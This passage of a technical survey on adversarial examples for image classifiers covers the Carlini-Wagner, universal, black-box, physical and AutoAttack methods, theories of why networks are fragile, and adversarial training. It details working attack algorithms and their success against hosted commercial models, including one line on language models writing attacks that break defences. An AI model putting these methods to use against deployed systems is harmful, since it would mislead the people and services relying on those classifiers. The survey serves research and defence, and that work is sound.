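| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The network is the same in every row. A developer who tested it only with images made on an ordinary copy would conclude that attacks hardly affect it.

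### Carlini and Wagner's objective

Carlini and Wagner returned to the original aim of finding the smallest change that produces a chosen label $t$, but they replaced the loss. Their L2 attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big).$$

Here $Z(x')_i$ is the logit of class $i$, its score before the network converts scores to probabilities. If the target's logit is 4 and the highest other logit is 7, then $f = 3$. With $\kappa = 0$, $f$ falls to zero once the target's logit matches the highest other logit, and further steps can then shrink the perturbation. A larger $\kappa$ makes the search continue until the target's logit exceeds the others by a clear margin, which helps the example transfer to other models.

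Losses based on probabilities are hard to optimize because the size of their gradient varies so much. For one of them, the average gradient was about $2^{-20}$ near the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the adversarial example, so a weight $c$ large enough to start the search was far too large by the end. Average distortion differed by up to a factor of about three among the seven objectives that Carlini and Wagner compared.

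They also removed the need to clip pixel values. They wrote each pixel of the altered image as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w_i)+1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1, and searched over $w$.

On CIFAR-10 the attack needed an average L2 distortion of 0.17 to produce the easiest wrong label. DeepFool, an earlier attack that repeatedly steps towards the nearest class boundary as if the network were linear, needed 0.85. On ImageNet, an L-infinity version could produce any desired label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value, whereas FGSM produced a randomly chosen label only 2% of the time. The attacks succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, which had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

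### One perturbation for many images

All these attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) instead looks for a single pattern $v$ that changes a network's label on most images. The algorithm starts with $v = 0$ and goes through a set of training images $x_i$. If $x_i + v$ already gets a different label from $x_i$, it moves on to the next image. Otherwise it finds the smallest extra change that pushes $x_i + v$ over the class boundary, adds this to $v$ and projects $v$ back into the budget. It repeats the pass until $v$ changes the labels of enough images.

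With a budget of 10 levels, the patterns computed from 10,000 training images changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new images, depending on which of six ImageNet networks the researchers attacked. A pattern computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed over 30% of GoogLeNet's labels. These figures include changes to labels that were already wrong, so they are not quite error rates.

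The patterns also transferred to other networks. One made for VGG-19 changed more than half the labels assigned by each of the other five networks, while patterns made for GoogLeNet changed 39% to 46%. An attacker who has such a pattern can add it to the next image without computing a gradient.

### Attacks that see only outputs

An attacker without the target's gradients can train a surrogate model to imitate the target. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, started with a small set of images, such as ten of each digit, and used the target to label them. They trained a surrogate on these labels and used its gradients to alter each image in the direction that most changed the surrogate's output. They then labeled the new images with the target, added them to the set and trained the surrogate again. Each round doubled the set and concentrated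 the queries where labels were most useful for training the surrogate.

FGSM-style attacks on the finished surrogate then transferred to the target. A network hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the altered inputs, and models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%. The researchers saw only the labels these models returned, not their parameters or probabilities.

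*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which needs no surrogate. It starts with an image that the target already misclassifies, such as random noise, and gradually moves it towards the original photograph. At each step it tries a random sideways move, then a small move towards the photograph, and keeps the result only if the target still misclassifies the image. If far fewer than half of the sideways moves succeed, it shortens them. On ImageNet networks, the final perturbations were about as small as those of gradient attacks. For VGG-19, the median squared distortion was about half that of Carlini and Wagner's attack but larger than DeepFool's.

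Some services also return scores, which give the attacker more information. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changes square patches of the image at random positions and keeps the changes that help the attack. It never estimates a gradient, so a defence that only makes gradients useless does not stop it.

### Photographed printouts

A camera adds blur, noise and lighting changes, which might erase a faint perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the sheets by hand with a phone and cropped the pictures automatically. They gave the photographs to Inception v3, the ImageNet network they had made the attacks against.

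For randomly chosen images and an FGSM budget of 16 levels, the network correctly classified 79.8% of the clean photographs and 36.4% of the adversarial ones. Its accuracy on the adversarial files before printing was 36.3%, so printing and photographing them had almost no effect on overall accuracy.

Kurakin and colleagues also tested a more refined attack, which took many small steps towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. It survived printing and photography less well than the simpler attack. At the same budget, the network's accuracy was 1.0% on the digital files but 60.0% on the photographs. Iterative attacks seem to depend on finer patterns, which printing and photography are more likely to destroy. The attack that works best on a digital file may therefore be a poor choice for a poster or a road sign.

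*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with six images and a newer phone. Printing destroyed the FGSM perturbations as well as the PGD ones. Six images are too few to say why plain FGSM survived in 2016 but failed in 2024. An adapted attack computed the loss from the photographed version, then passed the gradient back to the pixels as if printing and photographing had changed nothing. It reduced accuracy to zero in many cases.

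### Why weak attacks overstate robustness

Robust accuracy measured with PGD can be too high even if the attack takes many steps. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identified the fixed step size and the usual loss as two causes.

The gradient of the loss can vanish when a network is very confident. If two classes have logits 4 and 0, the wrong class has a probability of about 0.018, and the gradient is small but usable. Multiplying all logits by 100 leaves every label the same but reduces the wrong class's probability to about $e^{-400}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient then also becomes zero, so PGD has no direction to follow, even though the network is as easy to fool as before.

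Croce and Hein found this effect in a published CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. An attack using the usual loss left it at 79.67%, while stronger attacks reduced it to 40.22%. Their remedy was a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits:

$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the correct class's logit and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the first class correct, the loss is $-2/4 = -0.5$. It is still $-0.5$ if all three are a hundred times larger.

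Auto-PGD adjusts the step size during the attack instead of keeping it fixed. It starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$ and checks its progress at set intervals. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image so far.

AutoAttack combines four attacks whose settings stay the same for every model:

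- Auto-PGD with the usual loss.
- Auto-PGD with a version of the new loss that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries per image.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. The variety matters because any one attack can fail badly. On one model with a clean accuracy of 79.28%, FAB found no adversarial examples, but Square Attack cut accuracy to 20.44% and the full set to 18.50%.

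Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to retest 49 published models that had no random components. They measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, where the difference was 0.03 percentage points. The drop exceeded ten points for 13 models, and one CIFAR-10 model fell from a reported 31.4% to zero. Mądry and colleagues' public CIFAR-10 model fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, so their conjecture about PGD held up fairly well for their own network.

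### Testing in 2025 and 2026

*RobustBench* (2020) made AutoAttack the basis of a public leaderboard, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the leaderboard's standard tool. PGD alone still overestimates robustness. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one CIFAR-10 model has a robust accuracy of 51.31% under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack, both with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

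Full AutoAttack takes a lot of computation, so some researchers shorten it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB, uses a quarter of the test images and cuts the steps from 100 to 40. Its results can be compared with each other but not with full AutoAttack scores, because a weaker attack can only leave more images correctly classified. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses a milder attack because AutoAttack reduces nearly all ordinarily trained models to below 10% accuracy, which leaves little difference between them to measure.

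Other criticism concerns what a single leaderboard score leaves out. *VanillaBench* (2026) objects that RobustBench lists only robust models, so readers can't see how much clean accuracy each one loses compared with an ordinary model. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the leaderboard, with listed robust accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69% at 8/255. It argues for attacks under several norms because a model can resist one kind of small change and still be vulnerable to another.

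Attack software also needs testing. *AttackBench* (2024) compared more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks, with the same number of model queries for each, and found that very few outperformed the rest. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that a simpler attack, which directly targets classification errors, matches AutoAttack's estimates without repeated restarts.

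Croce and Hein called AutoAttack a minimum test, acknowledging that a defence may block all four of its attacks and still fail against one designed for that defence. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) presents such an attack for defences that add dummy classes, to which the classifier can harmlessly assign attacked images.

Designing an attack for each new defence takes expert work. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can automate this work by writing attacks that break published image defences. The results are easy to check by measuring the defended model's accuracy on the altered images.

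## Why trained classifiers are so easily fooled

Because networks are nearly linear, many tiny changes to pixels can add up to a large change in a score, but this doesn't explain why training produces weights that respond so strongly to patterns people can't see. Researchers have looked for the cause in the training images, the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, a shortage of data and the way networks store information.

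### Useful but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the invisible patterns classifiers rely on are real differences between classes. Photographs of cats may share some faint regularity that photographs of dogs lack. A network trained only for accuracy can learn to use that regularity, and an attacker can reverse it with a tiny change to the image.

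They made this precise for two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if it tends to agree with the label, which means that for some $\rho > 0$

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all images. It is robustly useful if the agreement survives the worst permitted change to every image, so that for some $\gamma > 0$

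$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta}\ y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

A useful, non-robust feature agrees with the label on average in unaltered images, but its average agreement becomes negative under attack. Suppose a measure of furriness has an average agreement of 0.8 with the label and an attacker can lower this by 0.2. The feature is robust because its agreement is still 0.6. A faint texture might have an agreement of 0.5 that an attacker can lower by 0.9, to −0.4, so under attack it points to the wrong class. Ordinary training uses both features because its loss depends only on unaltered images.

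For a linear feature with weights $a$ and an L2 budget of $\varepsilon$, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out the agreement under attack:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_2}{\sqrt{a^{T}\Sigma a}}.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the pixels, and the square root measures how much $a \cdot x$ varies between images. A feature is fragile if it relies on a direction in which images hardly differ, because a small change in that direction is then large compared with the natural variation between images.

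Goh also found a flaw in the definition. A mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile one unrelated to the label can count as both useful and non-robust, even though the fragile feature predicts nothing. The definition alone therefore cannot show that images contain predictive fragile patterns, and the evidence for them comes from two experiments with altered training sets.

### Rebuilding the training images

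If fragile features cause the weakness, removing them from the training images should produce a more robust network, even with ordinary training. Nobody can list the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used a network that had already been through adversarial training (training on attacked images regenerated against the current model). For each training image $x$, they started from a different, randomly chosen image and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until the network's second-to-last layer gave outputs matching those for $x$. They gave the new image the label of $x$. It should contain the features the robust network used, while any others come from the random image and are unrelated to the label.

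They then trained new networks on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 images and tested them on the normal test set. The budgets in the table are L2 norms. A change with a norm of 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, shifts each pixel value by about 2.3 brightness levels.

| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
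| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, rebuilt with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised robust accuracy from about 4% to 48% at the smaller perturbation budget, so ordinary training does not produce fragile networks from every dataset.

The gain shrinks quickly under stronger attacks. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with L-infinity attacks. At 3/255, robust accuracy was 42.2% for the network trained on rebuilt images and 3.7% for an ordinary one. At 8/255, the network trained on rebuilt images fell to 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network still had 61.6%. Crawford and colleagues then used the network trained on rebuilt images to rebuild the images again,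 and the results resembled those made with an ordinary network. They attribute this to robust features containing useful fragile ones, which ordinary training on the rebuilt images picks out again.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

The other experiment tests whether fragile features alone are enough to learn from. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they chose a target class and used PGD, with an L2 budget of 0.5, to make the network assign the image to that class. They then relabeled the altered image as the target class, so a picture that still looked like a cat might be labeled "ship". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

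When the targets were chosen at random, the visible content of the pictures was almost useless for predicting the labels. The new network still classified 63.3% of the normal test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and fish, it reached 87.9%.

A stricter version of the experiment shifted every label by one place, so that all cats became "deer" and all dogs became "frogs". Visible features then predicted the wrong label perfectly, and a network that relied on them would call a normal cat a deer and score close to 0%. Accuracy was 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the network's answers matched the shifted labels for 16.2% of the test images, so it had learned more from the faint perturbations than from the visible animals.

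Ilyas and colleagues also made the shifted dataset with a robust network instead of the ordinary one. Accuracy on normal images then fell to 5.8%, and agreement with the shifted labels rose to 65.5%. This suggests that the result depends on what the perturbations contain, not on a general effect of training with wrong labels.

The experiment also suggests why attacks transfer between networks. If two networks learn the same fragile features from the same kind of data, a perturbation that reverses those features should fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted dataset. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by attacks made against the original network.

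### Bugs as well as features

The online journal *Distill* published replies to this work in August 2019, several with new experiments. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that PGD might put faint traces of visible features into the images. He trained a linear classifier on the random-label dataset using only ten features, all provably robust. It reached 23.5% accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images, so this leakage may explain part of the 63.3%. (Goh compares his figure with 88%, which appears to be the Restricted ImageNet result.) On the shifted dataset the same method gave 6.81%, which is below chance. The shifted result is therefore better evidence for fragile features, because it shows no sign of leakage.

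Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations mattered at all. He trained a network briefly, until it classified 63.1% of test images correctly, and kept only the 18,768 training images it got wrong, unaltered and labeled with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these images classified 49.7% of the normal test set correctly. Wallace interprets this to mean that the wrong answers still carry information about the first network, so the new network can recover some of what the first had learned. This is a form of distillation, the training of one network on another's outputs.

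Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted the experiment but rejected the objection. A network that has learned to associate green backgrounds with frogs will label a horse on grass as a frog, and a second network trained on that error can learn the same association. They argue that the perturbations pass on useful features in the same way. Their best argument is that networks learn nothing from some datasets built from another network's errors, which distillation alone would not explain.

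Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, had built such a dataset. His attack tries to fool one network $f$ while ten others, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, trained from different random starting points, keep giving the correct label. With $t$ for the target class, it minimises

$$\text{loss}(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\text{loss}(f_i, x, y).$$

With a perturbation budget of 8/255, Nakkiran's adversarial examples fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Plain PGD examples fooled the attacked network 99.6% of the time and a newly trained one 52.1% of the time. When Nakkiran repeated the shifted-label experiment with his own examples, accuracy on normal images was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% with PGD. So an attacker can deliberately find perturbations that fool a single network but are unrelated to the classes.

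Nakkiran's PGD figures also weaken the original claim that networks prefer fragile features to visible ones. In his L-infinity version, the network's answers matched the shifted labels more often (40.4%) than the correct ones (23.7%). The preference therefore depends on the kind and size of the perturbation.

Nakkiran also described a classification problem with no fragile features. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. With pixels scaled from −1 to 1, a simple rule based on brightness withstands any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. A network trained on this data was also robust after a single pass, but once it had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 fooled it on almost every test image. In this case the weakness came from overfitting, which means fitting chance details of the training set.

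Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to rule out such bugs. They claim that fixing bugs won't be enough as long as networks also learn useful features that an attacker can reverse. Nakkiran's examples even fit their account of transfer, since the perturbations that a new network learned nothing from also failed to fool it.

### Errors are close in high-dimensional space

Another argument does not depend on features. In a space with many dimensions, a small set of errors can lie close to almost every point.

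In 2018 Gilmer, Metz and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem in *Adversarial Spheres*. The data are points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must tell which sphere a point lies on. The researchers could generate unlimited training examples. One network made no mistakes on millions of random test points, yet a gradient search restricted to the sphere found errors near ordinary points.

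Trained classifiers are easily fooled because of how points spread out on a sphere. On a sphere of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is usually close to zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. Suppose that a classifier errs only where the first coordinate exceeds $3.1/\sqrt{d}$. This region, a cap of the sphere, holds about 0.1% of the points. A typical point has a first coordinate near zero, so it is only about $3.1/\sqrt{d}$ from an error. For $d = 500$ this distance is 0.14, whereas two random points are about 1.41 apart. A cap is the best case, because any other set of errors with the same total area is closer to a random point on average. The networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained came near this limit.

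"Adversarial Spheres" also studies a simple network that separates two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, $\sum_i \alpha_i x_i^2 = 1$, which separates the spheres perfectly only if every coefficient $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. If a single $\alpha_i$ is 1.2, the network misclassifies the point at distance 1 along that axis. But a random point has only about 1/500 of its squared length along any one axis, so its classification depends on roughly the average of the coefficients, and a test set of random points is very unlikely to reveal the bad one.

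On the spheres, then, a classifier can become more robust only by making far fewer errors. On photographs, however, adversarial training in the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 0% to 70.90% while lowering clean accuracy from 95.25% to 90.83%. The robust network made more errors, but they were further from most images, so the ordinary network can't have been close to any limit that its error rate set on its robustness.

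Shafahi, Huang and colleagues proved more general results in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, also from 2018. One theorem concerns images with $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1. Take any classifier and any class to which it assigns at most half of all possible images. The share of that class that the classifier either gets wrong already or gets wrong after some change of L2 norm $\varepsilon$ is at least

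$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

The number $U$ is the highest density of the class, relative to images spread evenly over the whole space. If the class is spread evenly, $U = 1$, and a change of norm 1 is enough for over 99% of images. The formula doesn't depend on the dimension $n$, but the distance between two random images grows with $\sqrt{n}$, so the harmful change becomes smaller relative to that distance as images get larger.

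The theorem's guarantee depends on $U$. Nearly all possible images look like static, and photographs of cats occupy a tiny part of the space, so their density, and with it $U$, may be enormous. With $U = 10^{100}$, the formula gives no guarantee until $\varepsilon$ is about 8.5. An attack of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 norm of at most 1.7, so the theorem would not rule out a robust classifier in that case. If real photographs lie on a thin surface, $U$ is infinite and the theorem gives no limit.

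Shafahi and colleagues tested the role of dimension by enlarging MNIST digits to 56 by 56 pixels, which gives about as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. Classifiers trained on the enlarged digits were still much harder to fool than classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The variety of the images seems to matter more than the number of values.

### Robust learning may need more examples

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues studied how many training examples a robust classifier needs. Their main model has two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and a list $\theta$ of $d$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$. An image of class $y$ is $y\theta$ plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every entry.

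A learner with $n$ labelled examples can multiply each image by its label and average the results to get weights $w$. These weights equal $\theta$ plus noise of standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, and the learner classifies a new image $x$ by the sign of $w \cdot x$. The answer is correct when $y\,(w \cdot x)$, which is $d$ on average, is positive. Errors in the individual weights mostly cancel in the sum $w \cdot x$, so the classifier can be accurate even if each weight is very noisy.

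Under attack they no longer cancel. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of $\varepsilon$ lowers the score by $\varepsilon(|w_1| + \dots + |w_d|)$, in which every error in the weights counts in full. When noise dominates, each $|w_i|$ is about $0.8\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so the average score stays positive only if

$$\varepsilon \times 0.8\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} < 1, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad n > 0.64\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2.$$

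One example is enough for ordinary accuracy as long as $\sigma^2$ is no more than a certain fraction of $\sqrt{d}$. At that level of noise, robust accuracy takes a number of examples proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$. Schmidt and colleagues proved that every learning method needs at least on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples for robust accuracy, so no other method can do much better.

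Suppose $d = 21{,}168$, the number of values in a mini-ImageNet picture, with $\sigma = 7.6$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, half the strength of the class signal in each entry. After training on one example, the averaging learner misclassifies only about 0.7% of new images. An attacker can still fool it almost every time after it has trained on five examples, but its robust error falls below 1% after 25.

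The lower bound applies to a learner that knows nothing about $\theta$ in advance. A few-shot learner may already have learned which directions are reliable during meta-training, so the theorem is a reason to expect poor robustness only when robustness has to be learned from the support set alone.

How many extra examples robust learning needs also depends on the kind of data. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, every pixel is either black or white, so rounding each pixel to black or white before classification removes small perturbations. Robust learning then needs hardly more examples than ordinary learning. MNIST digits, unlike photographs, are close to this case.

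Ilyas and colleagues consider the result compatible with theirs, because a robust learner cannot use the fragile features, so it gets less information from each image and needs more images. But they argue that a lack of data would not explain why a new network can learn the correct classes from attacked images.

### Features that share neurons

In 2025 two groups looked for the cause inside the network. Many researchers think that a layer represents each feature as a direction in the space of its neurons' outputs. A layer with 500 neurons has room for only 500 directions at right angles to each other. A network that needs more features can use directions that overlap slightly, an arrangement known as superposition. If $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, with length 1, and $a_i$ is its strength, the layer's output is $h = a_1v_1 + a_2v_2 + \dots$, and reading off feature $j$ gives

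$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The classifier's reading for one feature includes interference from other features that overlap with it. This interference stays small in a normal image because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. For example, if fifty features each overlap with "truck" by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the reading for "truck", even with nothing truck-like in the picture.

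Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small models to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. When features occurred less often, the models stored more of them and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training instead made the models store fewer features.

Their evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet-18, is indirect because nobody can count its features. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's output as a combination of a few entries from a long learned list, on versions of the network with different degrees of robustness. The autoencoders reconstructed the output more accurately for more robust versions, which they take as a sign of less superposition. This is weak support because adversarial training changes much else in a network, though they could think of no other explanation.

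In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) controlled the overlap more directly. They gave small linear networks fewer hidden units than classes and predicted the best attack from the overlaps. The perturbations that PGD found pointed in almost the predicted direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical directions. Close agreement is expected, because in a linear network the predicted direction is the gradient of the score difference, which PGD follows.

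When a network had as many hidden units as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Whether attacks transferred between separately trained networks depended on how similarly the networks arranged their features. When the input features occurred independently, the arrangements varied and 5% of attacks transferred, but when neighbouring classes tended to occur together, the arrangements were nearly the same and 98% transferred.

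Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, with a narrow layer before the output. When this layer had two units for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes' scores, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten units, the correlation was only 0.16, but attacks still succeeded. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable.

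### Predictions that separate the explanations

Retraining the same network from a new random start helps show whether an adversarial example exploits a feature, meaning a regularity in the images, or a bug specific to the original network. Only an example that exploits a feature should also fool the retrained network. Crawford and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network and measured how much each adversarial example changed the average output of four retrained copies. Of the successful examples, 64.3% had almost no effect on the copies at a perturbation budget of 1/255, compared with 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Both kinds of weakness therefore exist, but bugs matter mainly for very small perturbations. At the budgets that most robustness tests use, PGD works almost entirely through features that the copies share.

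The two also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network to keep its loss low even when its weights change slightly. In Crawford and colleagues' tests, it cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but left the average change needed to alter shared features at 0.013 per pixel value, compared with 0.051 in an adversarially trained network.

It is less clear whether fragile features are as real as visible ones. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a real feature should also help networks that learn without labels. They used the method of Ilyas and colleagues to build robust and non-robust versions of Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, and divided each network's accuracy by the accuracy that the same kind of training achieves on normal images. Training with labels on the non-robust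 version gave 0.645 of normal accuracy. Contrastive learning, which teaches a network to recognise two altered views of one picture as the same, gave 0.074 on the non-robust version and 0.775 on the robust one. The fragile features therefore look more like shortcuts for one kind of training. But those in the non-robust version came from a network trained with labels, so the comparison may favour that kind of training.

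The explanations also differ in what they predict will improve robustness. If the problem is too little data, more training images should raise robust accuracy long after clean accuracy has levelled off. On the simplest geometric view, only a lower error rate should help, but the success of adversarial training contradicts this. If superposition is the main cause, a network with more capacity should be more robust when trained on the same images, whereas extra capacity should make little difference if the features themselves are fragile.

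### Whether people are swayed too

Another way to test whether a perturbation carries real signs of the target class is to show the attacked image to people. Such signs might influence them, whereas an accident of one network's training should not. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which people saw attacked images for less than a tenth of a second. The perturbations, which changed pixel values by up to 32 levels, made people more likely to choose the class the attacker wanted. However, changes of that size are visible, and people had little time to correct a first impression.

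Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit in *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception* (2023). They showed people two altered copies of one photograph, each pushed towards a different class, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, though the photograph might show neither class. People chose the copy pushed towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than two levels. The effect was small and doesn't mean that anyone mistook the object in the picture, but it suggests that some perturbations contain traces of the target class that people can pick up.

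*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) offers a possible explanation. Fragile features may respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which would make them less strange than they look.

Perturbations may look more meaningful when the attacked model is robust. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that successful attacks on one defended classifier, at a perturbation size of 8/255, quite often changed what the researchers saw in the images. If this informal observation holds, some apparent errors in robustness tests are reasonable labels for the altered images. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) found a similar difference in network-based models that predict activity in brain regions responsive to faces, bodies and scenes.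 Faint perturbations moved the predictions along brain-like directions when the underlying network was robust, but not when it was ordinary.

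## Training a fixed classifier to resist attacks

The most successful defence so far is to attack the classifier during training and teach it the correct labels of the attacked images. Szegedy and colleagues had tried this in 2013, but every adversarial example took a separate L-BFGS search. FGSM needs only one extra gradient, and in 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues used it to train on a loss that gives each image and its attacked version equal weight:

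$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{loss}(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{loss}\big(\theta,\ x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x \text{loss}(\theta, x, y)),\ y\big).$$

The error rate of their MNIST maxout network on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

In 2017 Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as one problem with the attack inside it:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \text{loss}(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

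The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with an allowed perturbation, and the developer trains the network to minimize it. If the inner maximum were small enough for every image, no allowed perturbation could fool the network, whatever method the attacker used. But training can only estimate that maximum with PGD, so a low loss on attacked images is evidence of robustness but doesn't prove it.

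### One training step

On CIFAR-10, a step of adversarial training in this version has four parts:

1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Attack each image with PGD against the current parameters, using a random start, seven steps of two brightness levels and a budget of eight.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, with their correct labels.
4. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the parameters, treating the perturbations as fixed, and update the parameters.

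The next batch needs new attacks because the network has changed.

Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, justifies treating the perturbations as fixed, even though the worst perturbation depends on the parameters. At a maximum, a slight shift in the perturbation has no first-order effect on the loss, so only the direct effect of the parameters matters. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum. Neither assumption holds here, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

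Their robust CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Very small networks that could learn to classify ordinary images failed when trained against PGD, giving every image the same label.

Each attack step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so a seven-step attack adds seven gradient computations to the one that training already needs. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as one without.

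Training with a one-step attack takes much less compute than training with a multi-step attack, but it can leave the network vulnerable to other attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports that a network trained with FGSM at a budget of 2/255 had 90.81% clean accuracy and 74.72% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. At 12/255, clean accuracy was 80.23% and robust accuracy was 0%. The network had learned to resist the single FGSM step but not other perturbations of the same size, so a developer who checked only clean accuracy or accuracy under FGSM would miss the failure. The paper's modified one-step method kept 32.13% robust accuracy at 12/255.

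### Setting the balance with TRADES

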